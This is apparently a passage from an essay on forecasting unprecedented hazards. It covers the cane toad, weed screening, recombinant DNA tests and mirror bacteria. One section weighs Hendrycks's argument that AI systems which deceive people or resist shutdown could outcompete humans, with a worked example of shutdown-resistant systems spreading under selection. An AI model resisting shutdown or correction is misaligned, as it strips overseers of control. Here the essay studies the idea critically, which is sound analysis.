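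It is also often unclear which assumptions about advanced AI are the cautious ones. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller knew that a larger cross section meant more danger, so they could make their result more trustworthy by assuming the largest one physics allowed. An AI system that understands people better may follow their instructions more faithfully, or it may deceive them more skilfully. An analyst who wants to assume the worst must first know which of these would happen.

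Bethe was also extrapolating downwards, from energies that experimenters had studied to lower ones, which is why he trusted his conclusion. Researchers who reason from today's AI systems to superintelligence are extrapolating upwards, which he said physicists should do only with great caution.

Suppose a developer argues that a new system has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose also that the argument has a one in ten chance of being flawed, which seems generous to the developer without a settled theory, and that the risk is one in a hundred if it is flawed. The formula then gives a total risk of about one in a thousand, almost none of which comes from the developer's own figure. The formula applies equally to an argument that catastrophe is nearly certain. Anyone who doubts that argument must rely partly on what they would have believed without it, and people disagree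 widely about what that should be.

The case counts against the objection that a claim about an unprecedented disaster cannot be scientific. Teller made a conditional prediction that if someone exploded a bomb of this kind in air, the nitrogen would burn and the fire would spread. Without waiting for the explosion, Bethe and Konopinski calculated that this was almost certainly false. Their calculation justified dismissing the worry, so anyone who cites the episode to dismiss warnings about AI would need a comparable calculation for AI, which nobody has yet produced.

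## Predicting which introduced species will do harm

Physicists could work out whether a bomb would ignite the air because they knew what makes a reaction spread. Biologists have no equation for what a species will do in a place where it has never lived, but they can learn from thousands of past introductions, including that of the cane toad, one of the most notorious.

### The cane toad in Australia

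In June 1935 Reginald Mungomery, a Queensland government entomologist, brought roughly 100 cane toads from Hawaii to northern Australia. Sugar growers hoped the toads would eat the greyback beetle, whose grubs fed on the roots of their cane. *TOAD ARMY LANDS* (Miller, 2012) reprints newspaper reports of what the promoters expected. The toad lived everywhere from Mexico to Argentina, so they thought it would thrive in Queensland. Growers in Puerto Rico valued it for controlling a similar pest. It also fed at night, when most useful insects were not out.

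According to the National Museum of Australia's *Introduction of cane toads*, nobody had studied what the toads might do to the environment, or even established that they would eat cane beetles. The promoters nevertheless had the support of a published paper, reviews by scientists abroad and the national science council, according to The Conversation's *Everyone agreed cane toads would be a winner for Australia*. An imported moth had also recently been very successful against prickly pear, a cactus that had overrun farmland.

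As the toads arrived, one newspaper pointed out that the Puerto Rican beetle returns to the soil every morning, where a toad can catch it, but the greyback stays in the trees for about two weeks. The promoters' prediction relied on the auxiliary assumption that the two beetles behave alike, but Queensland's own scientists already had observations against it. Walter Froggatt, a retired entomologist, warned that the toad could become as great a pest as the rabbit, and persuaded the federal health department to ban further releases. His colleagues accused him of "an incurable bias", and the prime minister lifted the ban within months.

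Shine, Ward-Fear and Brown (2020) found in *A famous failure* that sugar production did not rise significantly after the release. They suggest that the toads ate ants and poisoned large lizards, both natural enemies of the beetles, while rodents that eat cane became more common. Australia has no native toads, so many of its predators had no defence against toad poison and died when they tried to eat one. Froggatt had warned that the toad ate everything, bred all year and had no enemies. He was right that it would become a pest, but he seems to have missed that it would do harm mainly by poisoning predators. Researchers published the first survey of the damage to wildlife in 1975, forty years after the release.

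An introduced species, like some new technologies, can be hard to contain after release. A carmaker can stop production and recall a faulty model, but cane toads reproduce on their own. PestSmart's *How did the cane toad arrive in Australia?* reports that the imported toads multiplied at least 24-fold in captivity in less than two months, which gave Mungomery's team 2,400 to release that August. The toads also adapted as they spread. Ben Phillips and colleagues reported in 2006 that toads at the front of the invasion had longer legs and that the front was advancing about five times as fast as it had at first. The fastest toads reach new ground first and breed with each other there, which makes the next generation faster still. Volunteers have caught huge numbers of toads without stopping the spread. Self-copying software and engineered microbes share some of these properties, and a small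 trial of either can also have large consequences.

### What biologists predict from

To predict whether a species that has not yet arrived will do harm, a biologist can start with the base rate, the share of past introductions that did harm. For years the standard estimate was the "tens rule", which Mark Williamson and his co-authors developed from British records in the 1980s and 1990s. Under this rule, about one in ten imported species escapes into the wild, one in ten of those establishes a lasting population, and one in ten of those becomes a pest. Pests therefore make up about 1 per cent of the species that reach the wild and 0.1 per cent of all imported species.

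Later evidence mostly puts the share higher. Simberloff, Bortolus and colleagues call the rule a "zombie idea" in *Systematic and persistent bias against invasion science* (2024) and cite a rough estimate of 50 per cent for vertebrates. They explain that estimates keep rising partly because biologists have studied more species and learned to recognise subtler harm, such as a plant changing the soil. Some populations also stay small for decades and then suddenly spread, so a species classed as harmless today may do harm later.

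Biologists have never assessed the effects of most introduced species, and they are more likely to study the ones that cause trouble. What counts as harm is also partly a value judgement. In *The Invasive Ideology*, Chew and Carroll complain that their fellow biologists are too eager to demonise introduced species. The base rate of harm therefore depends on which species one counts, over what period and by what standard.

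Biologists compare climates to judge which species are likely to survive in a new place. A plant from a region with dry summers has a better chance in another such region. The toad's promoters reasoned this way and were right that it would thrive in the north. In 1947, however, officials using the same reasoning doubted that toads had reached Brisbane, because they thought southern Queensland was too dry for them to breed much. Climate matching assumes that a species can live only in conditions like those where people have already found it. The toads later spread into hotter country than some models had predicted they could. *Unwelcome and unpredictable*, by Shine and Phillips, counts the attempts to forecast their spread and impact among the failures of science.

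Some traits also help with prediction, since plants that grow from cuttings as well as seed, or that produce several generations in a season, establish more easily. But the most useful clue is usually whether the species has already been a pest somewhere else. The cane toad had what one newspaper called "irreproachable credentials" from Puerto Rico and Hawaii. However, Hawaii has no native snakes or land lizards, so the toad's record there could not show the main danger in Australia, which was that it would poison native animals like these.

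Biologists who want to use an insect against a weed can also run an experiment before they release it. In host-range tests, they keep the insect in quarantine, offer it close relatives of the weed, then more distant ones, and record what it eats and whether its young survive. These tests have a good record. Max Suckling and René Sforza found in a 2014 review that more than 99 per cent of the 512 agents released against weeds had no known significant effect on other plants.

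One of the worst exceptions was the moth that had encouraged the toad's promoters. Its caterpillars eat prickly pears, so it was safe in Australia, where no cactus is native. People later took it to the Caribbean, and by 1989 it had reached Florida, where it attacks native prickly pears. The moth's diet was the same in both places, so knowledge of its diet had good external validity, but whether that diet did harm depended on whether native prickly pears grew there.

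### The Australian Weed Risk Assessment

Border officials cannot run experiments on every plant a nursery wants to import, so many countries use questionnaires. The best known is the Australian Weed Risk Assessment, which came into use at the border in 1997 (Weber, Panetta and colleagues, 2009, *An analysis of assessment outcomes from eight years' operation*). An assessor answers up to 49 questions about a plant's history, climate and biology. The questions include whether it is a weed elsewhere, whether it has thorns, whether birds spread its seeds and whether it survives cutting or fire. Most worrying answers add a point or more, and some reassuring ones subtract points. A heavily domesticated plant, for example, loses three points. Officials accept plants that score zero or less and reject those that score about 6 or more. Plants in between need further evaluation.

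Paul Pheloung and two colleagues, who published the system in 1999, tried it on 370 plants already in Australia, of which 286 were weeds. It accepted none of the serious weeds and rejected only 7 per cent of the harmless plants. But the researchers had used these same plants to set the scoring, so the system was likely to do well on them.

*Consistent accuracy of the Australian weed risk assessment system across varied geographies* (Gordon, Onderdonk and colleagues, 2008) provided a better check by comparing tests from New Zealand, Hawaii, a wider set of Pacific islands, the Czech Republic, Japan's Bonin Islands and Florida. In each test, assessors scored plants whose behaviour in that place was already known. On average, the system correctly identified 90 per cent of the major invaders and 70 per cent of the non-invaders. Four of the tests added a short second set of questions for plants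 with intermediate scores. According to Gordon (2008), in *Accuracy and implications of implementing the Australian Weed Risk Assessment*, these questions cut the share of plants needing further evaluation from 27 to 10 per cent.

These are impressive numbers for a questionnaire that works in both Florida and the Czech Republic. Lonsdale (2010), in *Pest risk assessment and invasion pathways*, found them suspiciously good. Whether a plant invades depends on its surroundings and on chance as well as on its traits, and one prominent ecologist had called attempts to predict invasions futile. Lonsdale compared the tests with the standards medicine sets for screening and found several possible flaws:

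- Assessors often knew beforehand which plants were weeds, and some questions call for judgement.
- The samples tended to combine notorious weeds with clearly harmless plants, which are easier to tell apart than the plants importers usually propose.
- Researchers described plants as they grow after an invasion, but an official must judge them from how they behave at home, where pests and diseases hold them back.
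- Some plants counted as harmless may yet spread, since a few have taken centuries to do so.

The first three flaws would probably make the system look better than it is. The last could make it look better or worse, since an apparent false alarm may turn out to be a correct warning. A stricter test would score plants before anyone knows how they behave, and then wait. Gordon partly did this by scoring 100 species introduced to the United States since 1995, using only information from outside the continental US. The system would have accepted over 70 of them and rejected fewer than 10. These figures show how much the system would restrict imports, but it will take decades to find out whether its predictions were right.

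### What a warning is worth

Even if the published accuracy is right, most of the plants that a screen flags (does not accept) may be harmless. Suppose that 2 per cent of introduced plants become serious weeds, a figure that C. S. Smith, Lonsdale and a colleague took as likely in 1999. Suppose also that a screen flags 90 per cent of these weeds and 30 per cent of the other plants.

Out of 1,000 plants, 20 will become serious weeds, and the screen flags 18 of them. It also flags 294 of the other 980. Only 18 of the 312 flagged plants, or about 6 per cent, will therefore become weeds, compared with 2 of the 688 cleared plants, or about 0.3 per cent. A flagged plant is about three times as likely to become a weed as a plant picked at random from the 1,000 (6 per cent against 2 per cent), but it is still very likely to be harmless.

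The right response depends on the costs. Let D be the damage a weed would do and B the benefit of a harmless plant. If p is the chance that a plant becomes a weed, refusing it is better when

pD > (1 − p)B, or D/B > (1 − p)/p

The value of (1 − p)/p is about 16 (294/18) for a flagged plant, 49 (98/2) for an unscreened plant, and 343 (686/2) for a cleared plant. Suppose an official thinks a weed does 30 times as much damage as a useful plant does good. Without the screen, the official would admit every plant, but with it should refuse the flagged ones. An official who thinks a weed does 100 times as much damage would otherwise refuse every plant, and can use the screen to admit the cleared ones. If the ratio of damage to good is below 16 or above 343, the screen shouldn't change any decision.

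Smith and his colleagues applied similar reasoning to a screen that is right 85 per cent of the time. They concluded that officials should ignore it unless a weed does at least eight times as much damage as a useful plant does good. In 2007 Reuben Keller and two colleagues estimated the costs for Australia and found that screening pays for itself, even after counting the useful plants it keeps out. Both results can hold because serious weeds can cost far more than eight times what a garden plant is worth.

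The base rate also matters a great deal. Estimates for plants range from 0.01 per cent to 17 per cent, the highest being for pasture plants brought to northern Australia. At 17 per cent, the same screen would be right for 38 per cent of the plants it flags. *Lessons learned from testing the Australian weed risk assessment system*, by the team that ran the Florida test, adds that the tests differed in their share of weeds and in how much evidence they required for an answer. *Weed risk assessment* (2012), a review by the ecologist Philip Hulme, argues that even an improved questionnaire may do no better than knowing a plant's record elsewhere and how well the climate matches. It recommends planning for several possible outcomes and watching for new weeds, which often stay local long enough for people to find them.

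Machine learning has not removed these problems. UConn Today's *A New AI-Based Method to Help Prevent Biological Invasions* describes a model that University of Connecticut researchers trained on plants introduced to Caribbean islands, using data on their biology, preferred habitats and past invasions. They report over 90 per cent accuracy and found that a record of invasion elsewhere was among the best predictors. But high accuracy is weak evidence that a model can identify weeds when weeds are rare. If 2 per cent of plants become weeds, a rule that classes every plant as harmless is 98 per cent accurate but identifies none of the weeds. The researchers also don't yet know whether the model works outside the Caribbean, and say they may need to train separate models for other regions.

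### Choosing a comparison

Froggatt and the toad's promoters disagreed partly about the reference class. The promoters grouped the toad with animals that had helped sugar growers on other islands, while Froggatt grouped it with the rabbit and the prickly pear. The toad belonged to both classes, and counting the cases in each could not settle which was better for predicting what it would do in Queensland.

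An argument from analogy has the same difficulty. It infers that because two cases share some features and one had a certain outcome, the other will probably have it too. The philosopher Mary Hesse argued in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963) that this inference carries weight only if the shared features are causally connected to the outcome and no known difference would prevent it. Hawaii and Queensland both had sugar cane, beetles and a warm climate, but these features did not cause the harm to Queensland's wildlife. The harm came from native predators eating a poison that was new to them, and Hawaii had no such predators.

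An analogy can work between things that look nothing alike if they share the same mechanism, but without that, adding more similarities doesn't help. A good way to check an analogy is therefore to write out each step that led to the outcome in the first case and ask whether it would also happen in the second.

### AI as an invasive species

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, make the comparison with AI directly. They ask readers to imagine a new species of human that doesn't die of old age, thinks 30 per cent faster every year and can produce adult offspring for a few thousand dollars each. Such a species, they argue, would eventually have more influence over the future than ordinary people, and AI systems "could become like an invasive species" in the same way. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the underlying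 argument at greater length. Taken together, the two papers argue roughly as follows:

1. AI systems differ from one another, developers base new systems on successful old ones, and some kinds spread more than others.
2. Natural selection operates wherever these three conditions hold, and it tends to favour selfish traits.
3. AI systems will be able to think, copy themselves and adapt much faster than people.
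4. Companies and countries that give AI more control will beat those that don't, so people will lose much of their power to choose which systems spread.
5. AI systems could therefore outcompete humans.

Hendrycks's argument is about which AI systems people keep and copy, so it differs from comparisons between evolution and the training of a single system. It also differs from the "second species" argument, which relies on intelligence alone. As AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* sets it out, humans dominate other animals mainly because they are cleverer, so cleverer machines could dominate humans.

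The first premise is already loosely true of commercial AI. The second depends on what "selfish" means. Hendrycks uses the word for any behaviour that helps a system spread at people's expense, with or without intent, and says that a system which automates a job and leaves someone unemployed has often behaved selfishly. This definition would also cover the power loom. Even if markets favour selfishness in this sense, they may not favour systems that deceive people or resist being turned off. The argument therefore depends on Hendrycks's separate reasons for expecting those traits, such as that owners will keep a system that is costly to remove.

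The most developed reply is that people design AI systems and choose which to keep. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI meets the three conditions in the first premise but call these the bare minimum for natural selection. They write in their abstract, reprinted in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Breeders made dogs docile by choosing which ones had puppies, and developers could select obedient AI systems in the same way. Boudry and Friederich agree that systems reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous.

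An equation that Hendrycks mentions, due to the geneticist George Price, helps to show what the two sides disagree about. Let z be a trait, such as a tendency to resist being turned off, and let w be the number of copies or successors that a system leaves. The average value of the trait then changes from one generation to the next by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

where a bar means an average. The first term is selection, and it is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more successors. The second covers changes between a system and its successors, including any that developers make on purpose.

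Suppose half of all systems resist being turned off, and that these leave 20 per cent more successors than the others. Selection alone would raise their share from 50 to 54.5 per cent in one generation. But if developers also retrain one in ten of the resistant successors not to resist, the share would fall to about 49 per cent. Both sides can accept the equation because it leaves open whether selection or correction will be stronger. Hendrycks expects competition to weaken correction, whereas Boudry and Friederich expect people to keep selecting for what they want. The economist Tyler Cowen had this sort of gap in mind when he asked for a model instead of a string of verbal arguments in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023).

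The history of introduced plants partly supports each side. The weed questionnaire subtracts points for domestication because many crops do poorly without a farmer. But Australian officials chose pasture plants that grew vigorously and survived grazing, traits that also help weeds. Human selection offers protection only if the selected traits make the organism safer, or at least no more dangerous.

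AI systems also depend on human infrastructure. A toad needs insects and a little water, while a large AI system needs chips, electricity and people to maintain both, so the analogy fails at the step where the species spreads without help. Hendrycks (2023), in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, replies that people can also become dependent on AI. If power grids come to rely on AI systems, people may find it too disruptive to turn them off. That concern is reasonable, but it is about a society's dependence on a technology, and the cane toad provides no evidence about how often such dependence develops or whether people can reverse it.

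Calling a species "invasive" also assumes part of what the argument is meant to show, since biologists generally reserve the word for introduced species that spread or do harm. The neutral comparison is with all introduced species, many of which have no known ill effects. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* makes a similar point, that relations between species include mutual benefit as well as conflict, and says the question is which is more likely. The base rate of harm among all introduced species ranges from under 1 per cent to about half, depending on the group. None of these figures is a good estimate for AI, because the species counted lacked the advantages that Hendrycks expects AI systems to have.

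Superintelligence also lacks the best predictor in invasion biology, a record of harm elsewhere. Today's systems provide some record, but extrapolating from it to much more capable systems is a bigger step than using a model trained on Caribbean plants in Australia. Researchers can now measure parts of the mechanism. They could check whether systems that are harder to oversee or replace gain users faster than their rivals, and how often developers remove such traits from the next version. If developers reliably removed them even under strong competition, that would be evidence against Hendrycks's fourth premise, at least while people still decide which systems get built.

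## Judging the hazards of engineered microbes in advance

Biologists can't look up the record of a microbe that nobody has made, the way border officials can look up whether a plant has been a weed elsewhere. Those who feared such microbes instead worked out the steps by which one could do harm, then tested the steps they could test safely. They did this in the 1970s for bacteria carrying genes from other species. Since 2024 they have been doing it for mirror bacteria, which are hypothetical cells made of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life.

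### The worries behind Asilomar

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to join DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 to bacterial DNA, making what biologists call recombinant DNA. His group meant to put the virus's DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that grows in the human gut, but SV40 causes cancer in hamster cells. Pollack and Cobb (2022) recall in *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* that Pollack, then an instructor at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to say he feared the result might cause cancer in people.

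*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) recounts that SV40 had already reached people by contaminating some early polio vaccine. A survey in 1961 and 1962 found antibodies to it in many people who had received the vaccine, but nobody knew whether the virus would give any of them cancer.

Berg postponed the experiment, but splicing soon became much easier. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues asked biologists everywhere to put off certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks. The following February about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, their main principle was that each experiment's containment should match its estimated risk as closely as possible.

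The participants had very little evidence on which to base their estimates. Nobody had seen a recombinant bacterium do harm, and somebody had to make one to find out whether it could. Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist who attended, later described the benefits and hazards as "locked up in concentric circles of ignorance". *Trust in Science* treats containment as the participants' solution, because it let them study the danger before they allowed wider use. But Fredrickson, who became director of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) in July 1975, wrote in a later memoir that the rules restricted research so severely that they "hobbled" efforts to measure the actual risks.

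Some critics thought the rules were too weak. In *Summary of the Proposed Guidelines for Research on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, the biologist Robert Sinsheimer warned that no one could call back escaped organisms, whereas a government could stop production of a pesticide such as DDT. The philosopher Daniel Callahan argued that scientists were morally obliged to avoid harm but not to do this research, so they should lean towards caution.

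The cancer worry was a chain of events, each of which had to happen for the next to matter:

1. Bacteria carrying the viral DNA escape from a laboratory and somebody swallows them.
2. They survive in the gut, or pass the DNA to other bacteria that do.
3. The DNA gets out of the bacteria and into the person's own cells.
4. It still works there, and causes cancer.
5. The bacteria spread to other people.

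Biologists could test parts of this without risking an epidemic. In 1975 two British researchers, E. S. Anderson and H. Williams Smith, separately fed volunteers *E. coli* K-12 that carried no tumour virus. K-12 was the strain most laboratories used, and it had lived in laboratories since it was taken from a Stanford hospital patient in the 1920s. The bacteria usually disappeared from the volunteers within days. This was good evidence that K-12 would not survive long in the gut, but it didn't show whether the bacteria could pass on their DNA before they died.

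### The Rowe and Martin experiments

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at the NIH, led a test of the hypothesis that bacteria carrying the complete DNA of a tumour virus could, once inside an animal, infect it with that virus. They chose polyoma as a stand-in for a human tumour virus. Polyoma infects mice and causes tumours in newborn hamsters but is not known to infect people. Very small amounts of it infect a mouse, and an infected mouse makes antibodies, so a blood test would reveal even an infection that caused no illness. The team worked in a maximum-containment laboratory and used disabled strains of K-12 that could hardly survive outside the laboratory.

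The researchers fed some mice living bacteria that carried the viral DNA and injected others with the same bacteria. Other mice received the recombinant DNA in purified form, or phages (viruses that infect bacteria) carrying it. For comparison, the researchers also tested polyoma virus and bare viral DNA. In an especially important control, they cut the viral DNA back out of the recombinant DNA and injected it into mice, which became infected. If the bacteria proved harmless, damage to the viral DNA could therefore not be the explanation.

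The team published the results in *Science* in March 1979. The living bacteria infected no mice, whether the mice ate them or were injected with them. But some of the injected phages and purified recombinant DNA did cause infection when they carried two copies of the viral DNA joined end to end.

The same team (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979) measured how infectious the viral DNA was on its own, outside any virus or bacterium. When injected into mice, it was 10,000 to 100,000 times less infectious than the whole virus. Injecting a thousandth of a microgram or less was still enough, on average, to infect a mouse, but mice that ate at least a thousand times as much did not become infected. It was therefore difficult for this DNA to get from the gut into cells.

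The hamster results were less reassuring. About 10 per cent of newborn hamsters developed tumours after an injection of intact viral DNA, compared with 50 per cent when the team had first cut the DNA at a specific site. The same cut had made the DNA about five times less infectious in mice. A test for infection alone could therefore miss some of the cancer risk that had worried Pollack.

A null result in a few dozen animals also says little by itself about rare events. If none of 30 mice becomes infected, the true rate could still be as high as about 10 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Experimenters get around this with large doses. Suppose each of the 30 mice receives a billion bacteria. If each bacterium has the same small chance q of starting an infection, independently of the others, then

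q < 0.1 / 10⁹ = 10⁻¹⁰

or less than one in ten billion. This is a far stronger conclusion, and it depends on the auxiliary assumption that bacteria act independently.

### Two readings of the same results

Supporters of the research compared the bacteria with polyoma virus. By that standard, putting the viral DNA into K-12 had made it far safer, and the NIH used the results to argue for looser rules. Later in 1979, the critics Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon gave more weight to the positive results in *Nature*. Ordinary bacteria and their phages cannot give a mouse polyoma, but the experiments had shown that a recombinant phage could. Both comparisons are legitimate, the first for deciding whether to handle the virus or its cloned DNA, and the second for judging whether splicing can create a new route of infection.

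An opinion column in Grist, drawing on work by the historian Susan Wright, makes a harsher criticism about the choice of bacteria. It describes the transcript of a 1976 meeting at which NIH virologists recognised that a strain likely to thrive in animals would make a better scientific test, but chose weakened bacteria partly to avoid alarming the public. One participant called this "molecular politics, not molecular biology". The column adds that even the weakened bacteria gave some animals tumours, and that no major journal published the disturbing results. The charge of concealment seems too strong, since *Science* published the team's mouse results in 1979 and its hamster experiments that September.

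The complaint about the strain is fair. The experiments had good external validity for laboratories using disabled K-12, which the rules required for the riskier work. They were much weaker evidence about a hardy gut bacterium carrying the same DNA, and weaker still about bacteria carrying something other than a tumour virus, such as a toxin gene. According to Grist, the NIH nevertheless announced at a 1979 press conference that "this form of research is perfectly safe", which was more than the data could support.

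### What decades of use have shown

Berg had changed his mind about the danger by 1977, as did most of his colleagues. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics*, an April 1981 study for the US Congress, estimated that 80 to 85 per cent of recombinant DNA experiments could by then go ahead at the lowest levels of containment. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Promise and challenge of genetics*, the study found the early fears mostly ill-founded but did not consider the techniques "totally without risk".

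Diabetics have injected human insulin made by recombinant *E. coli* since 1982, and laboratories worldwide splice genes every day. Nobody has traced an epidemic or a case of cancer to the kind of accident Pollack feared. One reason is that a bacterium carrying foreign genes usually grows more slowly than its natural competitors, so it tends to die out unless someone gives it an advantage.

This record covers only the organisms that people chose to make, mostly in weakened strains and under rules that began at Asilomar, so it does not show that splicing genes can never produce something dangerous. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to develop a contraceptive for mice reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even some vaccinated mice. In the 1980s a committee of the National Academies had already sensibly concluded that regulators should judge an organism and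 the environment it will enter, not the method used to modify it.

Whether the scientists at Asilomar were right to be cautious depends on what they could have known in 1975. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the NIH's advisory committee, writes in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that scientists then had no firm basis for estimating the harm, and that the caution delayed the field by two or three years at most. People sometimes cite Asilomar as a false alarm, and Walters grants that the research turned out to pose no unique dangers. The scientists changed the rules when the evidence came in.

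### The argument about mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms. Living things use only one form of each major kind, with "left-handed" amino acids in their proteins and "right-handed" sugars in their DNA. Molecules often have to fit together to act on each other, and a molecule's mirror image may not fit. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala compares this to the way her left glove won't fit her right hand.

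A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, argued in *Science* that nobody should make one. The 38 authors, who published a technical report of about 300 pages with the article, included several people who had hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most had at first doubted that the danger was serious. Their argument has six links:

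1. Someone could eventually build a mirror bacterium.
2. It could find enough food to grow outside the laboratory.
3. The immune systems of people, animals and plants would respond to it poorly.
4. It would get into their bodies, multiply and often kill them.
5. Few natural enemies would keep it in check, so it could spread through many ecosystems.
6. Nobody could then contain it or reverse the damage.

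The claim that someone could build a mirror microbe is a forecast about technology. Adamala and colleagues put the ability at least a decade away. *The story of mirror life* (2025) gives estimates of 10 to 50 years, and Jack Szostak, one of those colleagues, explains there that the timing depends on how many of the steps prove hard. The remaining links in the argument are conditional predictions.

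The claim about food combines theory with experiments on ordinary bacteria. The laws of chemistry are the same for mirror-image molecules, apart from an effect far too small to matter here. A mirror bacterium given mirror-image food, or food that has no handedness, would behave exactly as its ordinary counterpart does on the corresponding diet. Ordinary *E. coli* grows well on nutrients without handedness, so mirror *E. coli* would too. This inference is about as secure as Bethe's reasoning about nitrogen. It is less certain whether soils, seas and bodies contain enough of these nutrients. Adamala and colleagues think they often do, but accept that a mirror bacterium would start at a disadvantage because it could not use much of the food its competitors eat.

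The immune link has the most support from experiments on mirror-image molecules. Immune cells normally cut up foreign proteins and display the pieces to other cells, which helps start antibody production. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably provoke antibodies. In an early example from 1993, Howard Dintzis and colleagues immunised animals with a small bacterial protein and with its mirror image, and only the natural form produced antibodies. But one purified protein is a poor stand-in for a living mirror cell, which would carry thousands of different molecules and damage tissue as it grew.

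Some evidence suggests that certain natural defences would still work against mirror bacteria. Because chemistry is symmetrical, a mirror-image drug acting on an ordinary bacterium is an exact reflection of an ordinary drug acting on a mirror bacterium. Researchers can therefore learn how some natural defences would affect a mirror cell without making one. In 1990 David Wade and colleagues tested mirror versions of antibacterial peptides, short chains of amino acids that animals such as moths and frogs use against infection. The mirror versions killed ordinary bacteria about as well as the natural ones did, apparently because these peptides damage the cell's outer membrane without having to fit a particular molecule. The natural peptides should therefore be able to kill mirror bacteria. This result does not refute Adamala and colleagues, who claim that immunity would be severely impaired,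 not that it would vanish, but it does suggest that a purely theoretical argument from handedness can overstate the danger.

The claim that mirror bacteria would cause lethal infections is mostly a judgement, because nobody has measured how a whole animal would respond to them. Ordinary bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and the immune system clears them. People born with certain immune defects can die of microbes that rarely harm anyone else. Mirror bacteria might kill in the same way if they disabled the immune response as thoroughly as such a defect does.

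The claim that mirror bacteria would escape their natural enemies is better supported for phages than for microbial predators. Phages have to attach to a bacterium and use its machinery to copy themselves, so theory strongly implies that existing phages could not infect a mirror one. Adamala and colleagues are less confident about the larger microbes that eat bacteria, and say only that mirror bacteria "may be resistant" to many of them. They then rely on a comparison with introduced species to argue that mirror bacteria could spread worldwide. The cane toad showed that this kind of comparison supports only a loose prediction, even when biologists can study the animal beforehand.

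The last link, about control, rests on experience with laboratories and on judgement about scale. Accidents happen even in high-containment laboratories. Researchers might make a mirror bacterium that depended on a nutrient absent from nature, but it could evolve to live without the nutrient, or someone else could remove the dependence. Mirror antibiotics could protect some patients, but nobody could treat whole forests and oceans. Adamala and colleagues write that they "cannot rule out" pervasive lethal infections across many species, though they don't claim that catastrophe would follow.

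### Objections and the proposed restraint

The most useful scientific objection concerns infection. kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language report from 2026, notes that British government science advisers said reversed molecules might help a bacterium evade immunity but might also hinder it from infecting ordinary cells. Many bacteria cause disease by attaching to a particular molecule on a cell or by poisoning the cell with a toxin that must fit its target, and reversed versions of these attachment molecules and toxins would mostly fail.

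Adamala and colleagues anticipated this objection. They argue that a bacterium that the immune system barely resists may not need special tools, since it can enter through a wound and grow. Their case then depends even more on how badly immunity would fail and how fast the cell could grow on the food available in a body. If growth were slow, even a weak immune response might be enough to contain it.

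Another objection is that broad restrictions could obstruct valuable research. Ting Zhu, a biochemist in China who makes mirror-image molecules, argued this in *Nature* in 2025, adding that mirror organisms remain a distant prospect. Mirror molecules break down slowly in the body, which makes them attractive as drugs. Adamala and colleagues also want work on such molecules to continue, and The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* similarly supports international rules and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA while allowing useful mirror molecules. In practice, then, the two sides disagree about how close to a living cell researchers should be allowed to get. Supporters of a ban see the long wait as an advantage, because a rule is easier to agree on before anyone has invested much in the work it would prohibit.

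Adamala and colleagues place the burden of proof on those who would build a mirror organism, and would keep the restriction unless "compelling evidence" emerged that mirror life posed no extraordinary danger. Their proposal allows tests that could produce strong evidence against particular links in the argument for danger, for instance by showing that immune cells respond vigorously to a broad mixture of mirror molecules. Critics could still object that the most compelling evidence would come from the forbidden organism itself.

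So far the restraint is largely voluntary. The synthetic biologist John Glass, another of the 38, said in 2025 that almost everyone agreed that creating mirror life was a very bad idea, according to Focus.ua's *"Дзеркальне життя" — дуже погана ідея*. The article adds that scientists know of no group actively trying to create it. kz24.news reports that in 2026 the UN secretary-general's scientific advisory board warned of potentially catastrophic consequences, the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy for preventing anyone from creating mirror life, and specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss it. The argument has persuaded many experts without a decisive experiment.

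### Testing a claim link by link

In both episodes biologists took a claim about something that did not exist and split it into smaller claims, some of which concerned things that did. If the harm can happen only when every link holds, its probability is

P(harm) = P(L₁) × P(L₂ | L₁) × P(L₃ | L₁, L₂) × …

where each term is the probability of a link given that the earlier ones hold. Five links at 80 per cent each give a total of about 33 per cent. If a test shows that one of them has a probability of only 1 in 10,000, the total falls to about 1 in 24,000, and it would be only 1 in 10,000 even if the other four were certain. One good experiment can therefore settle a long argument, provided that the links cover every route to the harm. The polyoma tests did nothing to exclude a bacterium that made a toxin, which would need no viral DNA to enter anyone's cells.

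The formula also makes it easy to underestimate a risk. Multiplying six cautious guesses gives a small number, but the guesses may all be too low for the same reason. For mirror bacteria, several of the probabilities depend on how much biology relies on handedness, so evidence that raised one would probably raise others.

The most doubtful step in the feared recombinant DNA scenario was that working viral DNA would pass from a gut bacterium into its host's cells. Rowe and Martin could test almost exactly that step with a real virus, living bacteria and whole animals, because a mouse virus was a good stand-in for a human one. The result for disabled bacteria left some uncertainty about hardier ones, which researchers could have reduced by repeating the test with a stronger strain.

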